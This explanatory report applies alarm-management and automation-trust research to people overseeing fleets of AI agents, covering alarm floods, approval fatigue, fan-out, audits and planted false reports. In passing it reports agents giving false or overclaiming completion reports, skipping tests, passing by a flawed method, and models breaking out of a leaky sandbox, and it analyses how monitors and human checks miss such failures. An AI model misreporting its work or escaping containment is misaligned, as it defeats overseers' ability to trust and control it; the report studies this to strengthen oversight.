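The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of plant operators and automation vendors, commissioned experiments from Louisiana State University to test whether such limits were correct. David Strobhar and Craig Harvey, who were involved in the work, describe it in Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* In the first experiment, students ran a simulated pipeline for ten-minute periods with one, two, five, ten or 20 alarms each. The students responded equally fast with up to ten alarms, and more slowly with 20. The slowdown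 was smaller when the display grouped alarms by priority instead of listing them by time.

*Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, Harvey and Knapp, 2011) reports the second experiment, in which 25 pipeline and refinery operators each ran six one-hour scenarios with between 15 and 30 alarms every ten minutes. The operators took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. At 30 alarms in ten minutes, a queue began to form. The operators kept up with the high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on the low-priority ones.

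If each alarm needs 26 seconds of undivided attention, one person can deal with about 23 in ten minutes. If 30 arrive every ten minutes, the backlog grows by seven each time and passes 40 within the hour. Even at the faster pace of 19 seconds per alarm, the two operators at Milford Haven would have needed almost 44 minutes to deal with the 275 alarms there, with each handling half.

Most of the professionals preferred the grouped display, but it helped them less than it had helped the students. Strobhar and Harvey suggest that this may be because the second experiment used the recommended split of 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high priority. At 30 alarms in ten minutes, that split produces one or two high-priority alarms, which are hard to miss in any list. The students' alarms were split evenly across the priorities, so they received three or more high-priority alarms even at ten alarms in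 ten minutes.

Professionals and students performed about equally well at ten alarms in ten minutes, but at 20 the professionals were about twice as fast. A team that tests a new overseer when there are few alarms will therefore learn little about how that person would cope with many.

### Why removing alarms may not help

Several experiments have failed to find the expected benefit from shortening the alarm list. Stanton, Harrison and colleagues review two of them in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*. In one, by Sanquist and Fujita, software removed 80% of the alarms and coloured the rest by importance. The people using it took more control actions and needed longer to bring the plant under control than those with the full list. In the other, a logical filter produced no measurable improvement.

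Stanton and colleagues suspect that alarms that look redundant help operators follow how a disturbance develops. If a filter removes them, operators have to search for that information on other screens. At Toledo, for example, the repeated high-flow alarm was a nuisance but also the best clue to where the liquid was coming from. A deadband would have kept the first alarm and dropped the repeats, while a cruder filter might have removed them all.

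Cutting alarms reduces how many arrive each minute and raises the share that are important. To find out which change matters, Stanton and colleagues asked 45 volunteers to pick out target messages from a scrolling list while also comparing pairs of rotated figures. The targets made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the messages, and a new message appeared every one, four or eight seconds.

The volunteers did worse at one message a second than at the slower rates, and did equally well with a message every four seconds and every eight. The share of messages that were targets made no significant difference, but with only five people in each combination of rate and share, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A wasted response also took only a mouse click. For an overseer who spends ten minutes on each alarm, the share of alarms that are real matters, as the calculations of predictive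 value showed.

Tests with full crews have also found small effects. In a study for the NRC, published in 2000 as NUREG/CR-6691, professional nuclear crews handled simulated accidents with different ways of displaying, filtering and suppressing alarms. The crews preferred some of these systems to others, but performed about as well with one as with another. One possible reason is that they had all the other displays and could talk to colleagues. Stanton and colleagues conclude that designers should put more effort into defining alarms well at the outset, and presenting them well, than into blocking alarms that have already gone off.

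### Finding the pattern in a flood

The experiment closest to conditions at Toledo tested ways of presenting alarms. Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* describes how the ASM Consortium tested 45 operators from four plants run by the South African company Sasol on floods averaging 110 alarms in ten minutes. The console at Toledo averaged 102 every ten minutes in the hour and a quarter before the fire. In each flood, the operators had to identify where the problem was, which alarms were important and what was wrong.

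Operators used either a conventional list, with the newest alarm on top, or one of two displays with an overview of the plant's equipment areas. The researchers taught everyone to use the overview to choose an area, show only that area's alarms, look for a pattern, and acknowledge the alarms together. Operators who followed this method recognised more of the abnormal conditions, and combining it with a display that also arranged each area's alarms by time gave the best results.

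Many operators went back to their old habits and treated every display as a single list. Some thought they were doing better that way because they noticed fewer alarms, and the training had included no feedback to correct this impression. An overseer who clears a long list of messages quickly could make the same mistake.

Most agent dashboards give each agent its own row or window. That makes it easy to see whether agent 7 has stopped, but hard to see that agents 2, 7 and 15 have all failed on the same database. The payments team could add a second view organised by what its agents share, such as the test server, the refund code and the connection to the card processor.

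### Why the guidance is stricter than the experiments

Trained operators in the Louisiana experiments kept up with 20 alarms in ten minutes, and Stanton's volunteers could sort 150, but the recommended limit is ten. The numbers differ largely because "handling" an alarm meant different things. The volunteers only had to recognise a message, whereas the Louisiana operators had to respond on a simulator. A real operator may first have to work out what caused the alarm, as with the high tank level, which requires checking six flows.

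Strobhar and Harvey gave the operators in their experiments almost no work besides answering alarms, to find the upper limit on how many a person can handle. During an upset, an operator also adjusts valves by hand, talks on the radio and watches for the next problem. At 26 seconds per alarm, an operator who only answers alarms can handle 23 in ten minutes. If the other work takes half the time, that falls to between 11 and 12, close to the official limit.

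The Louisiana scenarios lasted an hour at most and put nobody at risk of injury, while the alarm flood at Toledo lasted nearly 12 hours. Strobhar and Harvey call the official targets conservative, which is reasonable for limits that must hold for tired people as well as fresh ones. More recent experiments at the Politecnico di Torino, in Italy, have used a simulated chemical plant to study alarm design together with written procedures and computer advice, which is closer to the real job than studying alarms alone.

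### Counting minutes instead of alarms

At the 10% setting of the payments team's monitor, the overseer gets 28 alarms a day, an average of one every 17 minutes, which easily meets EEMUA's goal for normal running. But each alarm takes ten minutes to check, so the checks take up 58% of the day. Limiting the number of alarms makes sense in a control room because most take about half a minute. For agents, the team should limit the total time spent checking alarms.

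Falling behind also begins well before the day is full. If alarms arrive at random and each takes *s* minutes, an overseer who is busy for a share *ρ* of the time will, in the long run, start on the average alarm after a wait of

*ρs* / [2(1 − *ρ*)].

With 28 alarms a day, *ρ* is 0.58 and the average wait is seven minutes. The wait rises to 15 minutes with 36 alarms and 35 minutes with 42. With 48, the checks fill the day and the queue keeps growing. These waits assume that the overseer does nothing but these checks.

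Taking urgent alarms first solves part of the problem, but only as long as few alarms are high priority. If 5% of the 42 alarms are, those wait less than five minutes on average, because the overseer only has to finish the check in progress and any other urgent one first. The professionals in Louisiana did the same when they let low-priority alarms wait.

The waiting time is also a reason to revisit the threshold. Compared with the 10% setting, the 5% setting adds 24 minutes a day to the combined time for checks and repairs, but it raises ten fewer alarms, which would free 100 minutes of the overseer's day and cut the average wait to about three minutes. A team with one overseer would probably do better with the 5% setting.

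### Sixty alarms from one broken server

Suppose the server on which all twenty agents run their tests fails. Each agent raises three alarms: its tests have failed, it can't repair them, and its task is late. Sixty alarms arrive within a few minutes. Checking them at ten minutes each would take ten hours, although only the server is broken.

The remedy is to group the alarms by cause. The team lists the services its agents share and has a small program check each one every minute. When the test server stops answering, the overseer gets a single alarm that reads "Test server down since 2:00 p.m.; 20 agents affected." The program groups the other 60 alarms under it, and the overseer can still open them. After the fire, the Toledo refinery added similar rules that let one common alarm stand for several related sensors, which engineers call logical suppression.

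State-based alarming changes which alarms are active according to what the equipment is doing. A pump that operators have deliberately shut down doesn't need a low-flow alarm. Similarly, an agent rewriting a module will break some tests for a while, so the team could activate the test alarm only once the agent reports that it has finished. An on-delay would help with tests that occasionally fail for no good reason, as long as the delay is short compared with the time available to respond. A five-minute delay is harmless if the overseer has an hour to respond, but it is too long if the agent is deleting records.

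Software can usually pause an agent at once with little disruption, whereas a refinery's distillation tower keeps filling while the operators think. One developer quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how people supervise coding agents, built a relay that passes messages between two agents and, if anything unusual happens, freezes and alerts the developer. If the payments agents paused whenever the test server failed, the alarms would stop multiplying, and most could wait. The exception is an agent partway through an operation such as a deployment, because the team may have to let the operation finish or undo it.

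### What suppression can hide

To deal with the flood of alarms at Toledo, an operator shelved two of them, which hid them for a limited time. Both were for a high level in a tower that was filling with naphtha, which later overflowed into the fuel gas system. Shelving a known alarm is normal practice, but here it also removed a reminder that the problem was getting worse.

Grouping alarms carries a similar risk. Tests might fail for 19 agents because of the server, and for a twentieth because that agent broke the refund code. While the program holds all 60 alarms, the twentieth agent's three look like the rest. The program should therefore rerun every held check once the server recovers, and show any alarms that don't clear as new ones. Some alarms, such as one for refunds with no explanation in the log, should never be grouped.

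The signal that starts the suppression also has to come from a source the agents can't write to. If the program accepted any agent's report that the test server was down, an agent whose own code made the tests fail could silence the alarms for all twenty agents, including its own, perhaps by misdiagnosing the failure.

Agents' reports may need more checking during an outage, since *AgentDecept* linked broken tools, among other conditions, to misleading reports. An agent that can't run its tests may skip them and still report that they passed. While the server is down, the team could suppress the "tests failed" alarms but hold back every "task complete" report until the tests have run.

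### When people stop reading the requests

EEMUA's warning that operators will abandon an overloaded alarm system also applies to agents that ask for permission. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems involving AI agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. Some users did so to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

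Others keep the prompts on but stop reading them. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping the review when short of time. The study warns that a long record of approvals may reflect only fatigue rather than trust in the agent.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what such fatigue could do to safety. A guard program sends risky-looking actions to a human reviewer, whose chance of judging the *n*th one correctly is

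max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)),

where *C* is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With *C* at 25, the reviewer is perfect up to the 25th action, right 60% of the time on the 45th, and down to the minimum of 20% by the 65th.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge. With *C* at 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the guard sent every action to the reviewer. The lowest share was 42%, when the guard sent only 64% of the actions. For a reviewer with twice the capacity, the figures were 39% and 22%. Turan stresses that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue curve and that nobody has measured such a curve for people reviewing agents. Unlike the simulated reviewer, the Louisiana operators slowed down and put off less important alarms.

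Reducing the number of requests is still safer than relying on people to keep reading them. According to Anthropic figures cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut its permission prompts by 84%. The sandbox has to be set up correctly, because nobody reviews what happens inside it.

### How many agents one person can oversee

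Most evidence on how many agents one person can oversee comes from software developers, and it points to a small number. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users of coding agents at Microsoft. Eight of them usually ran three sessions at once, and the most anyone normally ran was eight, although one described sending small, separate jobs to 20 cloud sessions. The developers most often missed signals that an agent had hit an error or asked a question, which could leave it waiting unnoticed. In *Your parallel Agent limit*, Osmani (2026) paraphrases the programmer Simon Willison, who described being worn out by 11 a.m. after running four agents in parallel.

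Better displays somewhat raise the number of agents a person can supervise. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that plans which tasks can run side by side, shows each agent's status and flags those that need attention. Sixteen developers each spent 20 minutes on six coding tasks with the dashboard and 20 minutes on six similar tasks without it. With the dashboard, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and the number the developers thought they could comfortably supervise rose from 2.56 to 4.00. They also finished an average of 5.69 tasks with it, compared with 4.19 without it.

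They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. The experiment also didn't require them to review the code, so it measured how many agents a person can keep busy. A person can probably verify the work of fewer agents than that. Even with one agent, a person can't read everything it writes. Long and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents produced text six to nine times as fast as an average adult reads.

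Research on robots offers a way to estimate the number for a particular job. In 2004, Dan Olsen and Stephen Bart Wood defined a measure called fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep working:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time.

Activity time is how long a robot works usefully after each instruction, and interaction time is how long the person needs to give it the next one. Each payments agent delivers a report every 48 minutes. If the overseer spends ten minutes checking each report, the fan-out, or number of agents one person can oversee, is 4.8. If the overseer needs another five minutes to recall what the agent was doing, the fan-out drops to 3.2.

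With the monitor at its 10% setting, the overseer checks only reports that raise an alarm. The twenty agents together raise 28 alarms a day, so each agent needs attention about once every 343 minutes, and the fan-out rises to 34. But 34 agents would raise about 48 alarms a day, which would take up all 480 minutes of the working day, and a queue would grow. With twenty agents, the overseer has some time for bursts of alarms and for other work, but only by leaving the other 172 reports unread each day. The number of agents a person can oversee therefore depends on how good the monitor is.

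The fan-out also changes if agents can work while they wait. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes simulations and tests in which an agent that lacks a requirement can search for it, ask a person who isn't always available, or work on parts of the job that don't depend on the answer. A payments agent unsure whether a refund needs approval could likewise prepare the next refund in the meantime. The tests used a script that always gave the right answer in place of a person, so they don't show how well a real overseer would answer the fortieth question of the day.

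Nobody has established a general limit on how many agents an expert can reliably oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists this as an open question and expects the answer to vary with the field and the stakes. The payments team could find its own limit by starting with five agents and adding a few at a time, while tracking how long alarms wait and how many false reports the random audits find among those the overseer accepted. If either figure starts to climb, the team has added too many agents for one person, even if the overseer feels able to cope.

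## Matching the overseer's trust to the accuracy of the display

An overseer may feel able to cope with twenty agents only because they have stopped checking most of them. Psychologists call trust calibrated when a person relies on a system as much as its accuracy warrants. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, describes the two ways to get this wrong. A driver who trusts the car too much is unsafe, while one who trusts it too little keeps the wheel even when the car would drive better.

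An overseer's trust also has to vary with the kind of claim. The payments team's 200 daily reports are right 95% of the time. Suppose that 30 of them say something is live in production, and that 22% of those are seriously false, compared with 2% of the other 170, which still makes ten false reports in total. By the earlier estimates, a ten-minute check is worthwhile when the chance that a report is false exceeds 6.25%. An overseer who applied the 5% average to every report would therefore check none. One who knew the two rates would check the 30 deployment reports, which would take five hours a day and save an average of 17.6 hours of repairs.

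### How operators gain and lose trust

Several early experiments on trust in automation used a simulated pasteurisation plant, which people could run automatically or by hand. *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) found that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even one that did not affect the plant's performance. The more the operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to a separate component.

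How competent an agent seems is a poor guide to whether its work report is accurate, because much of that impression comes from the quality of the writing. An overseer could doubt a sound fix because a heading is misspelled, or trust a faulty one because the summary is tidy.

Muir and Moray had reported that trust rests first on faith, then on dependability and finally on predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, followed the same procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability, not faith, best predicted overall trust. Their result casts doubt on the sequence but provides little evidence about whether distrust spreads. A later experiment with a different simulation gives reason to doubt that it does.

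Lee and Moray (1992) studied how trust changes over time in a similar plant. Trust rose steadily while the plant ran normally, fell when a fault occurred and recovered soon afterwards. They described this with an equation in which current trust depends on earlier trust as well as on performance and faults. In a much simplified version, a fault lowers trust by *D* points and a share *φ* of the loss carries over from each run to the next, so that after *n* runs the remaining loss is

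*D* × *φ*ⁿ.

With invented values, where trust first falls by 30 points and each run shrinks the remaining loss to 0.6 of its size, less than 3 points of the loss remain after five runs. If the payments overseer's trust behaved this way, an agent that gave a false report in the morning would regain nearly all the lost trust by mid-afternoon, even if the agent had not changed.

A false report that nobody notices doesn't lower the overseer's trust. If the overseer learns of only four of the day's ten false reports, the error rate will seem to be 2% instead of 5%.

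An overseer's memory of past failures can also mislead. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to recall a time when an agent had failed them. Only 36 described a specific failure of the kind the study covered, and their answers included 14 of the study's 23 types. When the users read short scenarios, at least one person recognised each of the 23 types from experience. How often people recalled a type was unrelated to how many had experienced it. An overseer's general impression of an agent is therefore a weak substitute for a recorded error rate.

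Lee and Moray also proposed that people choose between automatic and manual control by weighing their trust in the automation against their confidence in their own ability. An overseer who has not read the refund code for months might accept an agent's report about it, even if they trust the agent little, because they lack confidence in their own check.

### Why reliable automation is harder to watch

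Bainbridge (1983) argues in *Ironies of Automation* that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators also stop monitoring automatic controls that have worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A box marked "reviewed" beside each work report would probably fail for the same reason.

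Bainbridge adds that a computer may weigh more factors than a person can, and decide faster. The operator then can't check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Operators who only watch also lose the skills they need to take over, so the most reliable plants may need to spend the most on training.

Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for its effects until it no longer can. Similarly, when an agent retries a failing command or works around a broken tool, the overseer sees a smooth run. Bainbridge advises that automatic systems should fail obviously. For an agent, that could mean stopping at the broken tool, or at least stating the workaround in the first line of the report.

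Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency, meaning too little checking of an automated system, arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it.

### Meeting failures in training

Practice that includes failures may work better. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 23 engineering students run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. A computer aid raised alarms for faults, named their causes and recommended repairs. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for about half of the students and missed two of the ten faults for the others.

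In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. The students trained with failures had also looked at the system's readings more often when the aid reported no fault, about 19 times a minute compared with 14. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the groups did about equally well, with 22% of the warning-only group and 18% of the other group missing it. Experiencing one real failure seems to have prepared the warning-only group better than the warning had.

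The aid also diagnosed faults, and the training did not help students catch a wrong diagnosis. When the aid named the wrong cause for the last fault, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with no difference between the groups. The students who caught this error had checked an average of 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for the others. About a fifth of those who ordered the wrong repair had looked at every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong.

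Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by their group that had the opposite pattern. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. So distrust did not spread from one function to the other in these experiments, although it had in the pasteurisation plant. Perhaps a missed fault and a wrong diagnosis seem like different kinds of mistake, so seeing one doesn't lead people to expect the other. An overseer who learns to doubt an agent's report of "tests pass" might likewise still believe "refund issued".

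The groups were small. The test came on the same day as the training with the aid, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts.

### What people do when they can check

The students could look at the readings, but nothing directed them to the right ones. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested what happens when people can check each alarm against the truth. Across four experiments, 256 people inspected containers in a simulated chemical plant while doing mental arithmetic, and could earn extra money from both tasks. An alarm caught 80% of the bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied the share of alarms that were real from 10% to 90% by changing how many containers were bad.

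In the first experiment, participants could not check the alarms, and many showed the cry-wolf effect. In the second, they could open an image that always showed whether the container was good, though each check took about eight seconds and stopped their other work. Hardly anyone ignored many alarms in this experiment. When only 10% of alarms were real, participants checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. When 70% were real, they made the right decision only 82% of the time, because they more often acted without checking.

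Checking alarms reduced the amount of other work participants did. When at most half the alarms were real, they completed 19% fewer arithmetic tasks than participants in the first experiment. In the third experiment, a check took about 14 seconds, which reduced checking only slightly. The fourth experiment returned to the short check but added another task, which reduced checking more. When 90% of alarms were false, three of the 12 participants ignored more than 90% of them, although checking was as easy as before.

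The alarm system showed a green light when it found nothing wrong, so a green light is the closest match to an agent's report of success. When 98% of green lights were correct, participants almost never checked one. When 93% were correct, participants checked about 40% of them in the second experiment, but only about 9% in the fourth, when they had the extra task. The payments agents' reports are right 95% of the time, between those two levels, and their overseer has twenty agents to follow. This evidence suggests that making checks quick is worthwhile, but that a busy overseer will still leave most reports of success unchecked.

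### How closely people check agents

In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code for most of its individual and team plans so that an automated check, instead of the user, reviews each action. As evidence for the change, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

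Most requests are probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove people are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, which suggests they engage more when they can judge what they're shown. But users can also easily send a plan back for small changes, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

An experiment in the same publication gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

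Human approval was also weak as a backup to the automated check, which blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and missed 116. The testers had refused only six of those 116, so a person reviewing whatever the check let through would have caught about 5% of its misses. If the two had failed independently, the figure would have been close to 14%.

These numbers support a decision Anthropic had already made, and the company doesn't report how many harmless commands the automated check blocked in the test. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own code, so they had less to lose than most developers, which could explain some of the low score. Having less to lose is less likely to explain the fall from 17% to 5%, which Bainbridge's account of attention would predict.

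Someone could reply that approving each step was never the best way to watch an agent. In Anthropic's usage data, described in the first section, experienced users approved fewer individual actions but interrupted more often. Interrupting lets people focus on moments when something looks wrong instead of reviewing dozens of harmless requests.

The data are consistent with that reply but don't establish it. Anthropic notes that part of the shift away from approvals may reflect users changing a default setting to suit themselves. An agent that runs without prompts also does more in each turn, so there is more to interrupt. Above all, a count of interruptions doesn't measure the share of bad actions that people stopped. To find that out, someone would have to repeat the experiment with a dangerous action in a session without prompts.

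The survey by Mittal and colleagues leaves the same question open. Users who had experienced a type of failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than users who only thought it plausible, and they were more willing to delegate again. Experience may have made them better at spotting the failure. But people can only report the failures they noticed, which would make any type of failure seem easy to notice.

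Interrupting is probably the better method for an agent that visibly drifts off course. It can't help with a false final report, because the agent has already finished by then.

### Right answers from wrong methods

Checking the result may not be enough either. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent's figures fell within the allowed margin, so it appeared to have passed.

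When the researchers reviewed the agent's method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, but with another set of flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer. An overseer who counted this run as a success would have trusted the agent more because of a lucky error.

Passi and Singh argue that people can oversee an agent effectively only if they know what the system can and can't do, can see enough of its actions, have real control over them, and can step in early enough. They say that the builders of the systems they observed concentrate on ways to step in, such as pause buttons, and neglect helping people understand and observe the agent. A pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Like Bainbridge, they expect highly reliable agents to be harder to oversee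 than unreliable ones, because people become complacent.

The fieldwork covers a few cases in detail, so it shows how a check can fail but not how often. The 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment is at least what we would expect from the fieldworkers' argument when people have little more than a button to press.

### A display that can argue

The crew at Three Mile Island had to think of their own explanations for the hot drain pipe, whereas an agent will supply one when asked. Suppose the payments overseer sees that two servers still run the old version and asks the agent why. The agent replies that the servers are finishing existing requests and will restart shortly. That may be true, but an agent that had forgotten the two servers could write the same thing, so the reply has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should leave the overseer as doubtful as before.

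Passi and Singh think an agent's own account of why it acted is a poor substitute for an audit. Such accounts can contain errors that are hard to detect, and even a coherent account may not help the reader understand what happened. Follow-up questions helped in OpenAI's tests, but they helped less when the monitor saw only the answers.

Asking the agent for a prediction that could turn out to be wrong is more useful. If the agent says that both servers will report version 212 by 5:15, the overseer can check at 5:15, and the agent loses some credibility if its explanation was wrong.

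People may also react differently to a system that converses. *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) compared trust in automation with trust in human partners in simulated process control. In the first experiment, trust affected task allocation in the same way for both, but less strongly for human partners. If overseers treat an agent more like a colleague than a machine, they might keep giving it work after their trust in it has fallen. This is a guess, since the experiment predates such agents by two decades.

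An agent's accuracy can also change more suddenly than a gauge's. Many gauges drift slowly enough for a technician to correct them on a schedule, and replacing one gauge doesn't affect the others. A model update can change all twenty payments agents overnight, while their name, their tone and the overseer's trust in them stay the same. The overseer's habits may also stop working. In OverclaimBench, Claude Opus 5 always mentioned the gaps in its review, but Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes didn't. Someone used to Opus 5 would assume that a Sonnet 5 report with no gaps mentioned meant the review was complete.

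Audits would reveal such a change only gradually. If an update doubled the share of seriously false reports from 5% to 10%, a team auditing 25 reports a day with the 80% detection rate assumed earlier would find an average of ten false reports in a five-day week instead of five. At the old rate, the team would find ten or more by chance in about 3% of weeks. At the new rate, it would still have only a little over a 50% chance of finding that many in the first week. Until the team has new measurements, the overseer has reason to treat the updated agents as new ones.

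### Three practices and the support for them

The best-supported practice is to show raw evidence beside each claim. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, participants nearly stopped ignoring alarms when they could check whether the alarms were true, and they checked only slightly less often when checking took almost twice as long. But the evidence has to be selective. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They recommend letting users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it.

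It also helps if the overseer knows what the evidence should look like. In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to work out when a walking fly's legs touched the ground. A researcher checked such work by plotting the movement of the left and right front legs, which should be in opposite phase. If the plot shows them moving together, the researcher can see at a glance that something has gone wrong. The plot doesn't reveal some errors, such as a shift of every label by one video frame. The payments team could show the claimed and actual versions together in every deployment report, as the version alarm does. Such displays would also help people like the students who looked at every relevant reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

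Stating what was not checked has less support. It follows from Bainbridge's advice that automation should fail obviously, and it would let the overseer trust the checked and unchecked parts of a job to different degrees. But no experiment described here tested whether this changes what people do, and in OverclaimBench, agents' statements about how much they had checked were often false. The team should therefore have software produce the list from the tool log, because a statement such as "The agent opened 84 of 100 files" is more reliable when the agent didn't write it.

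The third practice is to train overseers on real false reports. The main evidence for it is one small experiment with students, in which missed faults fell from 80% to 18%. The benefit didn't carry over from missed alarms to wrong diagnoses, so the training set should include every kind of false claim the team has found, from a fix on the wrong branch to an invented refund. Overseers should also have to find the errors themselves, because the warning alone did so little. Bainbridge cautions that artificially raising the failure rate to keep operators alert would make them stop trusting the system. Practising on old reports in a separate session avoids that problem.

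Users seem to adopt some of these practices on their own. One participant in the survey by Mittal and colleagues had started reviewing code changes before accepting them, instead of trusting the agent's summary.

### What the EU AI Act asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

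These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Amendments that EU negotiators agreed in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because they are used for purposes such as hiring or credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety rules. An agent that maintains refund code would probably not count as high-risk.

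The experiments suggest that awareness alone is not enough. Every student in the study by Bahner and colleagues knew that the aid could fail, but most of those who had only been told so missed its first failure. Parasuraman and Manzey likewise conclude that instructions do not prevent automation bias. A provider that wants its overseers to catch errors will have to give them a warning, evidence they can check, and time to check it.

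## Testing the oversight and limiting what depends on it

An overseer with a warning, good evidence and enough time will still miss some false reports. The payments team can't tell from a quiet day how many were missed, because the day would look the same if the monitor had stopped working. Process plants have this problem with safeguards that sit idle for years, so they test the safeguards and limit how much can depend on any one of them, particularly on a person answering an alarm.

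### Proof tests

In a proof test, a technician creates the condition a safeguard should detect, or something close to it, and checks that the whole chain responds. To test a high-level switch on a tank, the technician raises the liquid to the switch and confirms that the alarm sounds in the control room.

A switch with a corroded contact gives no sign of the fault until the level rises. Engineers therefore estimate its probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safeguard does not work when it is needed. If a switch fails silently λ times a year on average, and technicians test and repair it every *T* years, the average probability is approximately

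λ*T* / 2.

The formula divides by 2 because a fault that starts at a random moment stays hidden, on average, for half the time between tests. If the switch develops a silent fault once in 50 years (λ = 0.02 per year), its probability of failure on demand is 1% with a test every year and 5% with a test every five years. If nobody ever tests it, there is an 18% chance that it will have failed after ten years.

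The test also has to exercise the part that fails. A technician who presses a button that sounds the horn has tested the horn but not the switch. If a test reveals only a share *c* of the possible faults, the rest accumulate until someone replaces the switch after *L* years:

*c*λ*T* / 2 + (1 − *c*)λ*L* / 2.

If yearly tests reveal 80% of faults and a switch stays in service for 20 years, this comes to 0.8% + 4%, or 4.8%. The 4% comes from faults the tests miss, so testing twice as often would reduce the total only to 4.4%. A more thorough test would help much more.

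At Texas City, the startup procedure required technicians to check all the alarms and instruments first. After they had begun, a supervisor told them there was no time to finish, then initialled the step as complete. BP started the unit although staff had reported faults in the level transmitter, the sight glass and a pressure control valve. It had also never investigated 18 earlier startups of the tower that had abnormal readings. Whenever the level in one of those startups rose above the transmitter's range, both high-level alarms should have sounded, so an investigation could have shown BP whether they worked.

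According to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, the Toledo refinery's new owner now tracks each time a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes, and its engineers decide what to change afterward. The payments team could similarly review each false report that a customer reveals, to find out which check should have caught it and why it didn't.

Proof tests take much less work for software than for level switches. Suppose the team's monitor silently loses access to the tool logs about once a month. If the team sends it a report they know is false once a week, the monitor will be without the logs about 12% of the time. If a program sends one every hour, that falls to less than 0.1%.

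A sandbox needs testing too. In the July incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems, an evaluation partner had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on that one layer of defence, and it now asks partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Before a series of runs, partners should also have the model try to break out, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

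### Planting false reports

Testing the overseer takes more care, because people behave differently when they know they are being tested. Airports have long used a method called threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. After the screener decides, the software reveals that the threat was fictional and records a hit or a miss.

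The payments team could plant false reports among the real ones in the same way. Each false report would need a matching fault for the overseer to find. For example, the team could pair a report that a fix is live with a test server that still runs the old version. The software would have to withdraw the report as soon as the overseer accepted or rejected it, before anyone deployed the work or another agent relied on the report.

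The planted reports should pass through the monitor as well as the overseer. At the 10% setting, the monitor flags 90% of seriously false reports, and the overseer's check finds 80% of those it examines, so together they catch 72%. The probability of failure on demand is 28%. If the team gave its planted reports directly to the overseer, it would measure only the overseer's check and get a failure probability of 20%.

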